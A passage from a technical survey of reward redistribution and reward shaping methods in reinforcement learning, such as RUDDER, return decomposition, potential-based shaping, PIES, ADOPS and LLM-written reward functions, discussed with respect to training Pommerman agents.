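Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced the best-known method. They train a network to predict the final return from everything that has happened so far, and each step earns the change in that prediction:

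$$\tilde{r}_t = \hat{g}_t - \hat{g}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{g}_0 = 0$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the prediction at step $t$. Suppose a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, so the prediction is the agent's chance of winning. If the agent starts with a chance of 0.5, the first step gets a reward of 0.5. If trapping its opponent then raises the chance to 0.9, that step gets 0.4. The opponent's death gets the last 0.1, and the rewards add up to 1.

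This only helps if the prediction changes at the decisive step. The last board of a game shows who is still alive, so a network could predict the result from that board alone and assign all the reward to the last step. To prevent this, the researchers feed the network the changes between consecutive states. If an agent picks up a key, for example, every later state shows the key, but the change appears only once. The network therefore has to store the event when it happens, which it can do because it is an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that lasts from step to step.

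The training loss also encourages early predictions. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes it in this form, where $G$ is the actual return:

$$L = (\hat{g}_T - G)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat{g}_t - G)^2$$

The first term penalises error in the last prediction. The second, with a smaller weight λ, penalises errors at every step, so the loss is lower if the network updates its prediction as soon as a decisive event occurs.

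### When the best policy stays the same

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution doesn't change which policies are best if the redistributed rewards in each game add up to its original return, because every policy then has the same average total reward as before. Predictions are rarely perfect, so RUDDER adds a correction of $G - \hat{g}_T$ after the last step to keep the total equal to the original return. A poor predictor can therefore slow learning, but it can't change which policies are best. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) gives a similar proof for environments that the agent sees only in part, as in team Pommerman.

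In the ideal redistribution, no move changes the expected rewards that come after it, so the agent can judge a move by its immediate reward alone. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies this condition to segments of a language model's reasoning.

The proof for RUDDER assumes that the agent doesn't discount rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an early reward counts for more than a late one. Suppose a policy raises the predicted chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 at step 50, but then always loses at step 250. Its rewards after the first step are +0.4 and -0.9, which add up to -0.5. Discounted to the start of the game, they are worth about +0.24 and -0.07, so this policy gets a higher return than one that stays at 0.5 and wins half its games. A good predictor would eventually learn that the position at step 50 leads to a loss under this policy and stop rewarding it.

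Because it keeps the best policy the same, redistribution doesn't cure passive play either.

### How well RUDDER works

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial games. In one, a time bomb goes off at the end. An agent that has reached the bomb by then has a 50% chance of earning 1,000 points, but it loses a little for each step towards the bomb and gains a little for each step away. RUDDER was faster at learning to go to the bomb than all the methods they compared it with, including Monte Carlo tree search.

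In another game, Trace-Back, only the first two moves matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. The table shows how many episodes three methods needed, averaged over 100 runs. Q(λ) is a temporal-difference method, and look-back advice, a form of reward shaping, was the best of the methods compared with RUDDER.

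| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Look-back advice (best version) | Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 996 | 4,036 | 14,720 |
| 10 | 1,186 | 10,982 | 44,017 |
| 20 | 1,049 | 35,852 | 186,874 |

RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes whatever the delay. Doubling the delay from 10 to 20 roughly quadrupled the episodes Q(λ) needed, which suggests growth with the square of the delay. The researchers call RUDDER's advantage exponential, but the growth in these figures is slower than that.

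The results on 52 Atari games were mixed. The researchers trained PPO with and without RUDDER, three times per game, for 200 million frames. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. RUDDER did much better in four games that the researchers selected for their long delays: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. Its final scores there were between 65% and 241% higher. They also looked into why it succeeded or failed in particular games:

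| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | Paid for the actions that steered the ball |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Paid for surfacing to refill oxygen |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Paid for moving towards the treasure |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Paid for irrelevant events |
| Q\*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 | The predictor fitted only the first levels |
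| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | The agent didn't find the rewards |

The last row shows a limit of every method of this kind, because an agent that never wins has no reward to redistribute.

Selvakumar later tested RUDDER on a watch-repair task. The agent sees the brand of a broken watch and decides whether to repair it, but learns the profit only 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to make the right decision 95% of the time. A simpler method took 1,532 episodes. It counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, and ignores the parts that change equally often whatever the agent does.

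A test like this could identify an opponent's self-destruction as something the agent doesn't control. But it only detects changes on the same step as the action. In Pommerman, it would detect that laying a bomb puts a bomb on the board, but not that the bomb kills someone 10 steps later. The watch task also had only two actions and five parts to its state, far fewer than Pommerman has.

### What a false positive win earns

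Suppose an agent sits idle in a sealed corner and the network estimates the agent's chance of winning at 0.5. At step 300, the opponent steps into its own flames.

| Step | Agent's move | Predicted chance of winning | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 to 299 | Idle | 0.5 | 0 |
| 300 | Idle | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The idle move at step 300 receives 0.5, although it had nothing to do with the opponent's death. The prediction correctly reflects the agent's improved chances at that step, but it doesn't show that the agent caused the improvement. If the agent had instead blocked the opponent's escape at step 290 and raised its own chance of winning to 0.8, the block would have received 0.3 and the step with the death 0.2, so the network would have rewarded both skill and luck.

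Redistribution can still remove much of the noise from a lucky win. With a plain policy gradient and a baseline of 0.5, all 300 idle moves get an advantage of +0.5. If the algorithm credits each move only with its own payment, and a baseline removes the payment at step 1, only the last move gets +0.5. By the reasoning in the simplified game, where the pushes were independent, this cuts the variance by a factor of 300. But if the algorithm credits each move with all the payments that follow, nearly every idle move gets +0.5 again.

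In the version that Arjona-Medina and colleagues analyse, the network predicts from the current state and the agent's chosen move, before the opponent replies. If the opponent traps itself, the resulting reward therefore goes to the agent's next move. Any other move in that position would have earned the same reward, so an accurate baseline subtracts it and the move gets no credit. The researchers prove that a perfect redistribution leaves the advantages unchanged from the original game.

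A network that is still learning can make worse errors. Suppose the agent tends to stand still whenever its opponent is trapped. If the network can't yet recognise a trap, it may learn that standing still predicts a win and reward the agent for standing still. When Li and colleagues compared RUDDER and other methods on their SkillLuck game, only their own replay method and the ordinary advantage gave zero credit to the irrelevant last move on the luck branch.

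### Fitting a reward to every move

Other methods learn a reward $\hat{r}(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and train the agent on these rewards instead of the original one. Least-squares return decomposition, which Yonathan Efroni and colleagues studied, fits rewards that add up to the return of each game:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

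This takes a lot of computation in long games, because the network has to evaluate every move to calculate a single error. The network can also reach zero loss without helping the agent. In Pommerman, it could assign +1 to the last move of a won game and 0 to all the others, which would leave the agent with its original delayed reward.

Uniform redistribution, which Tanmay Gangwani and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't need a network. The reward for a move is the average return of all the recorded games that contain it:

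$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid (s,a) \text{ occurs in the game}\,\right]$$

Spreading the final reward over the moves takes little compute, but it can't separate useful moves from useless ones that occur in the same games. Pommerman's boards are random, so most states occur in only one game. Each move then gets the result of that game, so all the idle moves in a lucky win get credit for it.

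Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, combine the two approaches. Their method picks $K$ of a game's $T$ moves at random, adds up their rewards, and multiplies the sum by $T/K$ to estimate the total. They prove that the loss is then

$$L_K = L_{\text{LS}} + \mathbb{E}\left[T^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t(\hat{r})\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

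The extra term penalises differences between the rewards within a game. It disappears when $K = T$, which leaves the least-squares method. With $K = 1$ and games of equal length, the method becomes uniform redistribution, apart from a constant factor.

The penalty discourages the network from assigning all the reward to the end of the game. Suppose the network assigns 1 to the last of 800 moves in a won game and 0 to the rest. A sample of 64 moves misses the last one 92% of the time, and the estimated return is then 0. Otherwise the estimate is 12.5. The average squared error is 11.5, whereas assigning 1/800 to every move gives an error of zero. The method therefore pushes the network toward equal rewards, which is a drawback if one move decided the game.

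Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, divide the return between parts of a game. They cut each game at a random step $c$ and train a network $f$ to give each part a score, so that the two scores add up to the return:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\tau_{0:c}) + f(\tau_{c:T}) - G\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tau_{0:c}$ is the part before the cut and $\tau_{c:T}$ the part after it. The reward assigned to a move is the score of the game up to and including that move minus the score of the game just before it. A second network learns the average assigned reward for each state and action, and the agent trains on those averages. Unlike a method that scores each move separately, this one can take the order of events into account. But it needs two networks, and the assigned rewards match the original return only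 approximately and on average.

Lin and colleagues also tried different numbers of cuts. With no cuts, the network only predicts the whole return, and with a cut after every move, the method becomes least squares. On the four tasks they tested, both extremes did poorly, and one or five cuts worked best.

### Which method works best?

Researchers have mostly compared these methods on simulated robots learning to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They withhold the usual reward for each step and give the agent the total at the end, after up to 1,000 steps. In 30 runs per task, Ren and colleagues' method generally learned faster than RUDDER and uniform redistribution, and ended with better policies. Lin and colleagues ran their method five times on each of seven tasks. It beat RUDDER on all of them and learned faster than the other two methods on most, but did slightly worse than both on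 HumanoidStandup.

These tasks suit methods that add up a reward for each move, because the return is such a sum. Spreading the reward evenly also loses little, because a robot that runs well at one step usually runs well at the next. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) reports that the correlation between each step's reward and the next one's was 0.92 for the one-legged robot Hopper and 0.88 for the two-legged Walker. In Pommerman, a decisive bomb may come between two long stretches of wandering, so RUDDER's poor results on these robots are weak evidence about how it would do there.

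Xiao and Jiao's own method predicts how uncertain each step's reward is, as well as the reward itself. For each step, it calculates the reward left over after subtracting sampled rewards for all the other steps from the return. If this differs from the predicted reward by $\delta$, and the predicted uncertainty is $\sigma$, the loss for that step is

$$\ell = \log \sigma + \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

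A large σ makes the network adjust less to an error, and the $\log\sigma$ term keeps the network from outputting a large σ for everything. With σ fixed at 1 and no random sampling, the method becomes least squares. The full method outperformed Ren and colleagues' method on most of six robot tasks. In Pommerman, it might reduce the effect of lucky wins, but a large σ still wouldn't show whether the agent or its opponent caused the result.

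*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a team's final reward among the agents as well as across the steps. In team Pommerman, this could in principle give less credit to an agent that camps while its partner kills both opponents.

Another recent method uses knowledge from outside the game. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model to identify which earlier events explain a result, then moves the reward to those events. If even earlier events explain one of those, the method can move the reward further back.

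They tested it on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, with all rewards withheld until the end. In games of up to 1,000 steps, their agent scored about twice as much as one trained with LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to divide the return. The two scored about the same in games of up to 150 steps. Plain PPO did little better than random play at any game length.

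A language model might well recognise that a Pommerman opponent blew itself up. One of Corcoll and colleagues' prompts lets the model name no events when the evidence is weak, which leaves the reward where it was. But their method always keeps the total reward the same, so the +1 for a lucky win would stay at the end of the game, and an algorithm that credits moves with all later rewards would still reinforce every idle move. To remove the effect of luck, the program would have to subtract it with a baseline or change the total, and changing the total can change which policy is best.

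### Predicting how near the end is

Terminal prediction leaves the reward alone and gives the network a second task. Kartal and colleagues added an output to their A3C network that estimates how close the game is to its end. This output shares most of its layers with the policy, so the network gets something to learn from at every step, even when the reward is zero. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{TP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad y_i = \frac{i}{N}$$

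Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate at step $i$, and the target $y_i$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At first, $N$ was the length of the current game, so the targets weren't available until the game ended, and the results didn't improve much. The researchers then set $N$ to the average length of the last 100 games, which made each target available immediately.

With this change, the target no longer depends on when the current game ends. If recent games lasted 200 steps on average, the target at step 100 is 0.5, whether the agent is safe or about to die. In a game that ends at step 50, the target only reaches 0.25. The network therefore learns to estimate how much time has passed, perhaps from how much wood is left. This may help it learn useful features of the board, but it doesn't identify which moves mattered.

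The total loss is A3C's usual loss plus 0.5 times $L_{\text{TP}}$. Kartal and colleagues chose this weight after tests on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. A weight of 1 drew too much of the learning away from the policy, and 0.25 gave less consistent results. They then compared the method with plain A3C, with three runs of each per task:

| Task | Result compared with plain A3C |
|---|---|
| Q\*bert and CrazyClimber | Clearly higher scores |
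| The other Atari games | Similar scores |
| BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot | Higher scores that varied less between runs |
| Pommerman, motionless opponent | Much faster learning |
| Pommerman, rule-based opponent | Faster learning and a higher average reward |

Three runs are few for methods whose results vary this much, although the Pommerman results improved against both opponents. The improvement against the motionless opponent can't come from handling lucky wins better, because that opponent never destroys itself. Against the rule-based opponent, the average reward again doesn't show how the agent won.

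## When do added rewards help, and when do they change the goal?

Reward shaping adds new rewards to a game, such as a small one for picking up a power-up, whereas reward redistribution moves the game's existing reward between steps. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the term "reward shaping" to B. F. Skinner, who trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

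Pommerman agents seem to need added rewards. Resnick and colleagues report that neither DQN nor PPO learned to play successfully against SimpleAgent without a shaped reward and a very large batch of experience for each update. Gao and colleagues rewarded Skynet for power-ups and enemy deaths, penalized it 0.5 for its teammate's death, and rewarded it 0.001 for entering a square that wasn't on a list of recently visited ones. The list stopped the agent from earning rewards by stepping back and forth.

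Without such precautions, an agent may pursue the added rewards instead of the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues recount a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a destination. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

### Rewards that cancel out

The bicycle would have gained nothing by circling if riding away from the destination had cost as much as riding towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

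$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a Pommerman agent's potential rises by 0.1 with each square it gets closer to its opponent. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.1 for a step closer, loses 0.1 for a step away, and gains nothing overall by walking in a circle.

Over a game of $N$ moves, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

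The potential of every state in between is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount both times, so the two terms cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ remains, but the agent's actions can't change it. If the final term is zero, shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this preserves the ranking of all policies, including which is best.

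Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the game. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a designer could add the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates instead of adding these rewards, and the agent would make exactly the same updates. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and the agent corrects that guess as it learns.

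### What happens when the game ends

The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on the state in which the game ends, and the agent can influence that state. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is the number of power-ups the agent has collected, which starts at 0. An agent that collects three power-ups and loses scores -1 + 3 = 2, while an agent that wins with no power-ups scores 1.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by setting the potential to zero in every state where the game ends. The last move of the lost game then takes the agent from a potential of 3 to 0, which subtracts 3 from its reward.

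| | Lost game, three power-ups | Won game, no power-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward | -1 | +1 |
| Total if the last state keeps its potential | +2 | +1 |
| Total if the last state's potential is 0 | -1 | +1 |

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no added reward on the last move. That doesn't work, because the agent would keep the reward of 3 it had already received.

The rule also applies when a game runs out of time. Pommerman ends at step 800, so a position reached at that step must have a potential of zero, although the same position at step 400 can have its usual potential. With several learning agents, breaking the rule can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Grześ cites proofs that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged when the rule is followed, even if each agent has its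 own potential.

### Why safe rewards may not speed up learning

Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback, which Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. If only the goal earns a reward, every failed game still has the same return, however close the agent came. Without discounting, a Pommerman agent that dies from its first bomb would likewise get the same total reward as one that dies in a close fight.

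An algorithm that learns from full returns may gain nothing from shaping. With a final potential of zero, shaping lowers the return from step $t$ by exactly $\Phi(s_t)$, which is the same as subtracting the potential as a baseline. If the algorithm already has an accurate baseline, shaping doesn't change the advantages. A3C can benefit more because it relies on value estimates for later states, and the potentials supply useful estimates before its critic has learned any.

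Cipollone and colleagues avoid the problem by training two learners at once. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as moving between rooms instead of between exact positions, and use the resulting values as potentials. One learner receives the added rewards, keeps them when the game ends, and chooses the moves. The other learns from the same moves but receives only the original rewards, and it provides the final policy. Cipollone and colleagues prove that this final policy converges to the best one. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from moves chosen by a different policy, which rules out A3C and PPO in their usual forms.

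The size of the potential also matters. Suppose an agent wins with three power-ups and its final potential is zero. Its last move earns 1 - 3 = -2. The total for the game is correct, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will at first treat the winning move as a mistake. Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential that prevent this. Their reasoning implies that potentials in Pommerman should stay between -1 and +1 if the initial estimates are close to zero, so that winning moves earn a positive reward and losing moves a negative one.

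They also show that adding the same constant to every potential except the final one can speed up learning. This changes the reward for each ordinary move by a fixed amount, which can compensate for initial estimates that are too high or too low. They tested this on an agent that had to cross a grid. When only the goal earned a reward, the agent failed to learn the route within 250,000 steps unless the constant matched its initial estimates.

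In a second version, the agent lost 1 point per step, and the matching constant made the potentials strongly negative. In some runs the agent then learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier game had timed out. Moving from a negative potential to zero earns a large reward, so any ending looked attractive at first. In Pommerman, the same adjustment could temporarily reward an agent for blowing itself up.

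### Turning advice into potentials

Designers often want to reward an action, such as laying a bomb next to an opponent, but this is hard to express as a potential. The obvious approach is to let potentials depend on actions as well as states, then give the recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that this penalizes the recommended action. Without discounting, an agent that takes it moves from a potential of 1 to 0, so it loses 1 point.

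Their solution was to learn the potentials. The designer specifies any reward for following advice, $R^{\dagger}$, and the algorithm learns a second set of action values Φ from the negative of that reward. It uses the changing values of Φ as potentials:

$$F_{t+1} = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s',a') - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

Once Φ is accurate, this added reward equals $R^{\dagger}$ on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent had to reach the bottom right corner, and the advice rewarded every move right or down. When they added the advice directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that kept earning reward and pursued the goal less and less. With their method, it learned faster than an agent without advice. They concluded that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero.

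Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. Harutyunyan was one of the co-authors of the correction. The added rewards shift the value of each action by the current Φ, and the original proof had used the initial one:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shift now depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best. This also follows from the method's purpose, because if the added reward equals the advice on average, the agent in effect maximises the game's reward plus the advice.

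Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a four-square grid, using advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Agents using the original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. The researchers then corrected the method by adding Φ back whenever the agent chose an action. Agents using the corrected method found the best route despite the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents given no advice.

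Their alternative, called PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary action values from the game, and the advice only influences its choice of action:

$$a = \arg\max_a\bigl[Q(s,a)-\xi\,\Phi(s,a)\bigr]$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent follows only what it has learned from the game. With PIES, the agent found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But the researchers faded out the bad advice over 5 games and the good advice over 50, choosing the speed that worked best in each case. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the right speed in advance.

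### When games are long

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but they can distract it from the game. To prevent this, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) add the bonuses during the game and subtract them all on the last move, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. This stopped agents from settling on poor policies in small grid games, and sometimes sped up learning.

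The method becomes impractical in long games with discounting. To cancel a bonus on the first of $N$ moves, a penalty on the last move must be $1/\gamma^{N-1}$ times as large as the bonus, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In an 800-move game with a discount factor of 0.99, a first-move bonus of 1 requires a final penalty of about 3,000. With a factor of 0.999, the penalty is about 2.2.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained with the 2024 method never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus one step later worked better, but not as well as the plain exploration bonus with no safeguard. PIES did well at first, then declined quickly as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Removing the added reward guarantees that the agent ends up training on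 the right goal, but the agent may still need the bonus to keep finding points.

The new method, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only if it would change which actions look good. It keeps separate value estimates for the game's reward (subscript E) and the bonus (subscript I). For a bonus $F$, it calculates

$$\Omega = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F$$

This correction would make the action look exactly as good as the policy's average. If the action is worse than average by the game's own reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus where necessary, just enough to keep the action looking worse. If the action is at least as good as average, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action from looking worse. When neither change is needed, it leaves the bonus alone.

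All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier safe methods, but only the one that phased in its corrections gradually during training clearly beat the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues compared most methods over 20 runs each, which makes the evidence stronger than for most results in this area, but it comes from a single game. The proof also assumes accurate value estimates, which are hardest to get early in training.

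*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adjust rewards or guidance as the agent learns. Researchers do not yet know how quickly the rewards can change without making learning unstable.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the added rewards as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and trained PPO agents with the reward function it wrote. After a trial of 500 games, a program checked the results for signs of common mistakes, and the model revised its code up to three times.

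The most common mistakes were misunderstanding the game's interface and what the researchers call reward flooding, in which the agent accumulates added rewards without completing the task. The model's first attempt sometimes made agents do worse than they did with no added rewards. In LavaGap, a small game about avoiding lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without added rewards, 38% with the model's first attempt, and 54% after revisions.

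The method worked much better in games with several stages. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. On an 8 by 8 grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% with revised added rewards. In KeyCorridor, revisions raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%, although results varied a lot between runs.

Further tests showed that the revisions themselves may not have caused much of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a full description of the interface and a list of common mistakes from the start, the benefit of revising depended on the task and the model. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generating several reward functions within the same training budget was also competitive with revising.

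These rewards aren't potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. The automatic check flags a high total reward combined with a success rate below 20%. In Pommerman, it would miss an agent that hides and wins half its games because its opponents blow themselves up.

### Why safe shaping preserves passive play

If waiting is the best policy under the game's own reward, shaping that preserves the best policy won't make attacking better. The clumsy attacker from the earlier example dies in 40% of its attacks and kills its opponent in 10%. Against an opponent that destroys itself in half of all games, its expected return is 0 if it waits and -0.3 if it attacks. If a potential adds up to 0.5 for approaching the opponent, the agent loses all of that added reward by the end of the game, so the expected returns remain 0 and -0.3.

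Shaping can still help if it makes the agent better at surviving its own bombs. Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state under the best policy as its potential. As Müller and Kudenko explain, the best action then earns exactly zero, and any worse action immediately earns a negative reward. When laying a bomb is the best move, the agent would receive no penalty for laying it but would lose points for stepping into a dead end afterwards. This would teach it to flee without discouraging it from laying bombs.

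Nobody knows these values before training. A simpler potential might be 0.4 lower whenever the agent is within range of a live bomb. The agent loses 0.4 as soon as it lays a bomb and gets it back when it reaches safety or the game ends, even if the game ends because the agent died. The total reward for the game doesn't change, but until the agent's value estimates account for the later gain, the immediate loss may lead a beginner to avoid bombs even sooner.

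ADOPS could also hinder a beginner from learning to use bombs. Laying a bomb is worse than average for a beginner under the game's own reward, so ADOPS would reduce any bonus large enough to make the beginner prefer laying one. The version that phases in its corrections would at least leave some time to practise.

Many of the added rewards in Pommerman aren't potential-based and change the goal. Skynet received 0.5 for an enemy's death, whoever caused it, and kept that reward when the game ended. Meisheri and colleagues also rewarded enemy deaths regardless of cause when they trained the agent that kept its bombs. They made its teammate blow itself up at the start, so the agent faced two opponents alone. It scored 1 if both died, 0.5 if one died and -1 if neither did, even if the agent had died too. They acknowledged that this might change its policy in unintended ways.

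This scoring raises the average reward for waiting. Suppose a hiding agent always survives, and each opponent independently destroys itself in half of all games. The agent wins a quarter of its games, so it averages -0.5 under the game's own scoring and +0.25 under the new scoring. The new scoring also rewards partial success in a fight, so the example doesn't show whether waiting became better than attacking.

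### Paying only for the agent's own kills

A designer who wants an agent that fights can deliberately change the goal by rewarding a win only if the agent's own bomb killed the opponent. The effect depends on how the designer scores the other endings. The table shows the expected returns for the clumsy attacker against an opponent that destroys itself in half of all games. A loss always scores -1.

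| Scoring | Waiting | One attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any win +1, tie -1 | 0.0 | -0.3 | Waiting |
| Own kill +1, lucky win or tie -1 | -1.0 | -0.8 | Attacking |
| Own kill +1, lucky win or tie 0 | 0.0 | -0.3 | Waiting |

Withholding the reward for lucky wins isn't enough if hiding still scores better than dying. If lucky wins and ties both score -1, attacking is better than hiding without discounting, however careless the opponent is, but discounting can reverse this. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a careful opponent, waiting until step 800 gives a return of -0.45, which is better than the expected return of about -0.50 from an equally clumsy attack around step 100.

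The new reward also removes noise. With it, the expert that never dies from its own bombs needs about 36 games each of attacking and waiting, instead of 800, to tell whether attacking the careless opponent is better.

The agent may win fewer games, though, because the clumsy attacker beats this opponent more often by waiting. The expert also gets the full reward for killing opponents that would have died anyway.

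A more serious problem is that the agent no longer gets credit for trapping an opponent beside the opponent's own bomb. It may even learn to let the opponent escape. Suppose blocking the exit raises the opponent's risk of dying from 50% to 80%, and if the opponent survives, the agent makes one clumsy attack with an expected return of -0.8. If lucky wins are scored as -1, the expected return is -0.96 when the agent blocks the exit and -0.90 when it doesn't. The agent therefore does better by leaving the exit open and trying to kill the opponent later with a bomb of its own.

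The same rule would remove the reward for standing diagonally next to SimpleAgent until it gets stuck on its own bomb, a trick designers may want to discourage. A reward based only on who laid the bomb is the same for this trick as for a skilful trap.

Kicked bombs and chain explosions also make it hard to tell which agent caused a death. A kicked bomb still belongs to the player who laid it, and if the agent's bomb sets off an opponent's bomb, the fatal flames may come from either. Gao and colleagues suggest changing the simulator to identify who laid and who kicked each bomb during training, so that the responsible agent can be rewarded or blamed. They didn't test the idea. The simulator could calculate this reward even in the team game, where the agents often can't see who laid a bomb.

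Scoring a lucky win between a tie and an earned win would avoid part of the problem. In the example, attacking is better than waiting if a lucky win scores less than -0.2. At -0.3, the expected return is -0.40 if the agent blocks the exit and -0.55 if it doesn't, so the agent also has a reason to set the trap. The right score depends on how dangerous the agent's own bombs are to it and how careless its opponents are, and both can change during training.

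The designer could therefore raise the score for lucky wins to +1 as the agent learns to attack more safely, much as some researchers fade out exploration rewards in competitive games. Once the agent rarely dies in an attack, the game's own reward favours attacking all but the most careless opponents. If the agent becomes that skilled before the change is complete, it no longer needs the modified reward to keep fighting.

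## How can an agent reach its first earned win?

A reward for earned wins only helps an agent that sometimes earns one, and in Pommerman an agent early in training usually dies from its own bombs first. Researchers have tried four main ways to get an agent to its first earned win.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner imitation | The agent copies moves chosen by a tree search while also learning from its own games | A simulator that can play ahead from any position |
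| Blocking fatal moves | A filter removes moves that lead to certain death | The rules for bombs and flames |
| Starting near the end | Early training games begin shortly before the end of a recorded game | A recording, and a simulator that can start from any position |
| Seeking new positions | The agent earns a bonus for unfamiliar positions, or returns to them and explores further | A measure of novelty and, for returning, usually a simulator that can restore saved positions |

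### Copying a tree search

A3C runs many copies of a game at once. In each copy, a program called a worker plays with the current network and sends its updates to a shared one. Kartal and colleagues used 24 workers and had one or more of them choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the search simulated 75 or 150 continuations in which all players moved at random, and its tree was at most 25 steps deep.

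A search worker also records the probabilities that its network would have given to each move. The imitation loss for a game of $N$ moves is

$$L_{\text{PI}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^i \log \hat{a}^i$$

Here $a^i$ is 1 for the move that the search chose and 0 for the others, and $\hat{a}^i$ holds the network's probabilities. If the network gave the chosen move a probability of 0.05, that move adds 3.0 to the sum. At 0.9, it adds only 0.1. The search worker's full loss is

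$$L = \underbrace{0.5\,L_v + L_\pi - 0.01\,H}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{PI}}$$

$L_v$ is the critic's error, $L_\pi$ is the policy loss and $H$ is A3C's bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The weight λ is 1 for search workers and 0 for the others, so the network gets feedback on every move of the search workers' games, including the moves that take an agent away from its own bomb.

Kartal and colleagues tested this on the small two-player board, with three runs per setting. They trained for 12 hours against the motionless opponent and three days against the rule-based one. Their learning curves left out the search workers' own games. Imitation sped up learning against both opponents and led to a better final policy against the rule-based one. Against the motionless opponent, the faster learning came entirely from earned wins.

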